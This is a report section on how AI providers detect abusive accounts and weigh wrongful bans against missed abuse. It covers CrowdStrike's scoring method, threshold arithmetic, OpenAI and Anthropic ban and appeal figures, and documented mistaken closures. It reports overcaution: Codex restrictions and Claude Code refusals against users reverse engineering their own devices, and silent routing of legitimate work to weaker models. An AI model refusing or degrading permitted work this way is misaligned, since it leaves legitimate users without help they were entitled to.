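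Few providers have enough confirmed cases to estimate these ratios well. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe how the security company CrowdStrike deals with this shortage. CrowdStrike looks for intruders who misuse its platform, for example by logging in with a customer's stolen password and switching off the customer's protections. Its system works as follows:

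1. Collect five kinds of data about each potentially risky action: the browser and device, the action itself, the IP address, the customer's company, and any related security investigation.
2. Discard ordinary events with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random until each event stands alone. Unusual events usually need fewer splits, which gives them a higher anomaly score.
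3. Score each kind of data separately, using warning signs that investigators have ranked from "somewhat bad" to "extremely bad", and reassuring signs that lower the score.
4. Combine the five scores and the anomaly score into one risk score.
5. Send the events with the highest scores to investigators, along with the signs that raised each score.

The third step limits how much repeated signs can add. The contribution of the worst level present is

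D = W(1 − e^(−αn))

where n is the number of signs at that level, W is its weight and α controls how quickly extra signs stop mattering. If W is 0.6 and α is 1, one sign adds 0.38, two add 0.52 and three add 0.57. Less serious signs add smaller amounts. This reduces double counting within one kind of data, but not between kinds, such as an IP address and a device that both look unfamiliar because an employee is travelling.

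The fourth step takes a weighted sum of the scores, rescales it to a number N between 0 and 1, and computes

R = N / [1 + W₀(1 − A)]

where A is the anomaly score and W₀ sets how much it matters. If N is 0.6 and W₀ is 1, an event with an anomaly score of 0.9 gets a risk score of 0.55, while one with an anomaly score of 0.3 gets 0.35. An event therefore needs to look both suspicious and unusual to rank near the top.

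The system caught 39% of 28 known cases from three months of records, compared with 4% for CrowdStrike's most serious rule-based alerts, and sent investigators 30% fewer alerts. The researchers had tuned the weights on the same cases, so a five-month trial on new data is better evidence. In that trial, investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%) and 71 of 1,925 from the rules (3.7%). Even with this higher precision, a provider that automatically banned every account the new system flagged would be wrong in about 87% of cases.

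Investigators could see why the system had flagged each event, so they noticed which signs kept causing false alarms. The researchers corrected or removed some of those signs. A language model provider could similarly combine template matches, timing and payment details into a score, but Drew and colleagues' results don't show how accurate that score would be.

### How certain a provider should be before it acts

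The right threshold depends on what happens to the accounts above it. Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, B the harm that a response would prevent if the account is abusive, and W the harm it would do if the account is legitimate. The response does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)W, which means

p > W / (W + B)

The harms in this table are invented and use arbitrary units.

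| Response | Harm prevented if abusive | Harm done if legitimate | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Slowdown | 20 | 3 | 13% |
| Identity check | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Ban | 100 | 900 | 90% |

With these numbers, the first detector's alarms are right only 8% of the time, which justifies a human review but nothing more. After the second check raises precision to 63%, slowing the account down or checking the user's identity would be reasonable, but a ban would not. These percentages are averages, so the highest-scoring accounts might justify a stronger response than the rest.

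The probability needed to justify a ban depends on the kind of abuse. If a banned spammer can open another account within minutes, the ban might prevent only 30 units of harm, and the required probability rises to 97%. If the possible harm is 100,000 units, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, a ban becomes worthwhile at 0.9%, and the provider would accept about 111 wrongful bans for every correct one. Refusing the dangerous requests would usually be better, because it could prevent most of the same harm without closing anyone's account.

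An identity check is less harmful than a ban, but some legitimate users lack suitable documents or don't want to give them to an AI company. Passing the check also doesn't rule out abuse, because proxy services already use false identities and users who give their real names may still intend harm.

Teams often set the threshold according to how much time their reviewers have. If reading each of the 10,890 flagged accounts takes ten minutes, reading them all takes about 1,815 hours, or 45 weeks for one full-time reviewer. CrowdStrike chose its threshold to limit the number of alerts. Staff can then read every alert, but this way of choosing a threshold leaves out how much harm the missed cases do.

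### What OpenAI and Anthropic do with flagged accounts

OpenAI has several responses short of a ban. According to its help pages, OpenAI may delay a request about cybersecurity or biology for extra safety checks, depending on the request's content and the account's recent activity. Instead of waiting, the user can choose a faster but less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how its coding tool, Codex, sent requests to the older GPT-5.2 when they looked like risky security work.

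API customers who use models with advanced cybersecurity abilities face stronger measures. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer may temporarily lose access to these models if their suspicious traffic passes a threshold. If the customer sends a safety_identifier for each end user, OpenAI may block only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. The restriction seems to last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests.

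OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and account closures among the company's general responses. OpenAI considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. It may tell users why it made a decision, but does not promise to.

Anthropic warns, suspends and bans users. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations and opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. People with banned individual accounts can still log in to appeal. If the ban was for breaking the usage policy, they can also export their data, which reduces the harm of a mistaken ban.

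### Ban and appeal figures

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's figures for the first half of 2026. The table also includes figures from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from the January edition, as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversed share of appeals | Reversed share of bans |
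|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. It may have used less precise detectors, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more of the kinds of user who can win an appeal.

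OpenAI's published totals are harder to use. The main figures in its *Trust & transparency* for early 2026 don't include the number of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes EU counts in separate spreadsheets, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that the spreadsheets classify warnings as suspensions, so a total of the "suspensions" would include users who never lost access.

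Online platforms in the EU reverse a much larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they overturned about 30% of 165 million such decisions. This doesn't show that Anthropic is more accurate, because most of these platforms offer quite different services from a chatbot, and the figures include removed posts as well as suspended accounts.

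### Why reversals don't measure false alarms

Anthropic's reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed. Unlike a detector's false-positive rate, it depends on who appeals and how the company judges their appeals.

Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts and 1,000 of the bans are wrong. If 100 of the wronged users and 300 abusers appeal, and the provider reverses 80 of the wrongful bans, the reversal rate is 20%. If another 900 abusers send automated appeals that all fail, the rate drops to about 6%, although the number of wrongful bans hasn't changed.

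Users did not appeal about 97% of Anthropic's account bans in early 2026. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers with thousands of disposable accounts, and others to people who didn't think an appeal was worth the effort or who moved to another service. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million of Anthropic's bans were mistakes. If every user who didn't appeal had broken the rules, the number could be close to 42,000. Both estimates assume that every appeal decision was correct.

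*DSA appeals*, an analysis of EU data, takes a more favourable view of the reversal rate, calling it the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate". It found that large platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. A sudden rise in one company's rate can be a useful warning, provided its appeals process hasn't changed.

A user can win an outside review of an account suspension even if the suspension was justified. The Appeals Centre, an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms in the EU, needs the disputed content to judge a case. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms fail to supply that content in the vast majority of account suspension cases. When they don't supply it, the user wins by default.

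A provider could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers check a random sample of its bans, which would measure precision. If 10% of 900 sampled bans were wrong, the standard error would be one percentage point. Dividing the estimated total number of wrongful bans by the number of legitimate accounts would then give the false-positive rate. OpenAI's 2024 EU report mentions regular checks by human raters but gives no error rate, even in its section on accuracy.

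### Documented mistakes

In the clearest recent case, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account on October 23, 2026 for "cyber abuse". According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the researcher, known online as log4j, had been reverse engineering a Samsung television he owned (taking its software apart to learn how it works). He lost about $500 in account credit. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologized, saying it had been "incorrectly deactivated".

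Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes similar trouble reported by other people, including warnings and restrictions for Codex users who worked on their own hardware or code, and refusals by Claude Code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the company did not prohibit reverse engineering and that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Koebler thinks AI companies are protecting hardware makers from customers who want to change their devices. OpenAI's apology makes it more likely that log4j's case was an error, but it doesn't explain why other users were restricted.

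OpenAI has also wrongly suspended or closed groups of accounts. It restored "incorrectly suspended" users after an incident that lasted just under three hours, according to a status notice from June 5, 2026 that the monitoring service Pulsetic copied in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly closed some accounts. The user who started the thread had read that OpenAI was nevertheless rejecting appeals without explanation.

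Users don't always recognize a mistaken restriction as enforcement. In late June 2026, Codex users noticed that their usage allowances were running out too quickly. IsDown's incident summary, *Codex Usage Limits Depleting Faster Than Expected* (2026), attributes this to abuse and fraud systems that wrongly limited some accounts for about three days. Users who think a limit is an ordinary fault won't appeal, so appeal figures may omit cases like this.

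The same problem can arise when a provider silently switches someone to a weaker model. When OpenAI sent some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2, it acknowledged that its detectors could mistake legitimate work for risky activity. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a forum thread, quotes the company's plan to notify affected users and let them regain access by verifying their identity. The notifications had not yet started, so some people could have received worse answers without knowing why.

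The many account closures that ChatGPT users reported on November 7 and 8, 2026 are harder to judge. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a customer on the $200-a-month plan whose account OpenAI closed because it was supposedly linked to one closed earlier. The customer denied having another account and said that OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. OpenAI told users how to appeal, but as of November 8 it had not published the cause or the number of accounts closed, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

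机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected users' reports of who had lost access. Those affected included people who had resold API credit or shared accounts, but also people who said they had done neither. OpenAI had recently limited how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card, so some users suspected a campaign against resellers. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell how many of these closures were mistakes.

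### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between users. An average false-positive rate of about 1% could mean a rate of 10% for one user in twenty and 0.5% for everyone else.

Security and safety researchers are at particular risk of being flagged by mistake because their work resembles the abuse they study. OpenAI approves some of them for wider access in advance, which should reduce false alarms, but approval covers only a particular person or organization, project and product. It may not prevent other kinds of enforcement either. One user who lost an account in November claimed to belong to an OpenAI cybersecurity access programme.

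A blanket exemption for researchers would be easy to exploit, and even a genuine record of security research doesn't rule out abuse. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had attacked.

People who share a network or use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another computer, can look like one operator with many accounts or a customer in a country the provider doesn't serve. The user from the access programme suspected that switching between VPN locations had caused the closure. Providers have a reason to check locations, but a mismatch should rarely justify a ban on its own.

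Cheap accounts pose a similar dilemma. Users in the November wave often mentioned student accounts and accounts from countries with lower prices, such as Turkey, Egypt and the Philippines. Resellers have a reason to seek out these discounts, so a discount may help predict abuse. But a detector that uses it will also cast more suspicion on honest students and honest users in those countries.

Speakers of less common languages may face errors that providers don't notice. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its older moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. The replacement, announced that September, improved results in 98% of the languages tested. In Spanish, Polish, Indonesian and several other languages, it did better than the old model had done in English. Those tests measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled text, so they don't show whether the rate of wrongful bans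 differs by language. Poor language support could also make a detector miss abuse.

Developers who use automated tools send far more requests than most people, so they collect more false flags. A provider can count violations per thousand requests instead of in total, but the total still matters for serious harms, and an abuser could lower their rate by adding harmless requests.

The owner of a flagged account may be a victim. Anthropic reports that criminals stole AI API keys in several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Banning the key's owner would have punished a company that had already been robbed. Cancelling the key and warning the owner would have stopped the attacker with much less disruption.

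This case also shows the harm of acting too slowly. Many victims of missed abuse are not the provider's customers and have no way to appeal. Anthropic describes related attacks that exposed millions of payment card records and gave the attackers access to tens of millions of airline passengers' records. A company that considers only its own users' complaints will tend to set its thresholds too high.

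Wrongful bans can also weaken detection. Koebler reports that people who reverse engineer devices are moving to models they can run themselves. No provider logs what they do with these models, and abusers can use them too.

### The privacy cost of checking

Reading more of an account's history can correct many mistakes. A question about how to bypass a login may look much less alarming after twenty messages about the user's own television. But in the example with a million accounts, reviewing every alarm means reading the conversations of 9,990 legitimate users to find 900 abusers.

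A provider can intrude less on users by first checking payment details or automated summaries like Clio's, and opening the conversation only if doubt remains. This keeps human reviewers from reading most users' conversations, but a summary may omit context that would have cleared someone.

Governments can also obtain conversations that a provider stores, which they could not do if the provider kept no text. OpenAI received 75 government requests for users' content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts, according to its report for that period. It received 146 requests in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small for a service of its size.

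Deleting the text can also hurt users who were wrongly banned. If the provider has deleted the conversation that led to a ban, a reviewer may have only a classifier's score to consider, and the user may be unable to show that the classifier was wrong. One compromise is to keep the flagged text until the appeal period ends and let the user see it.
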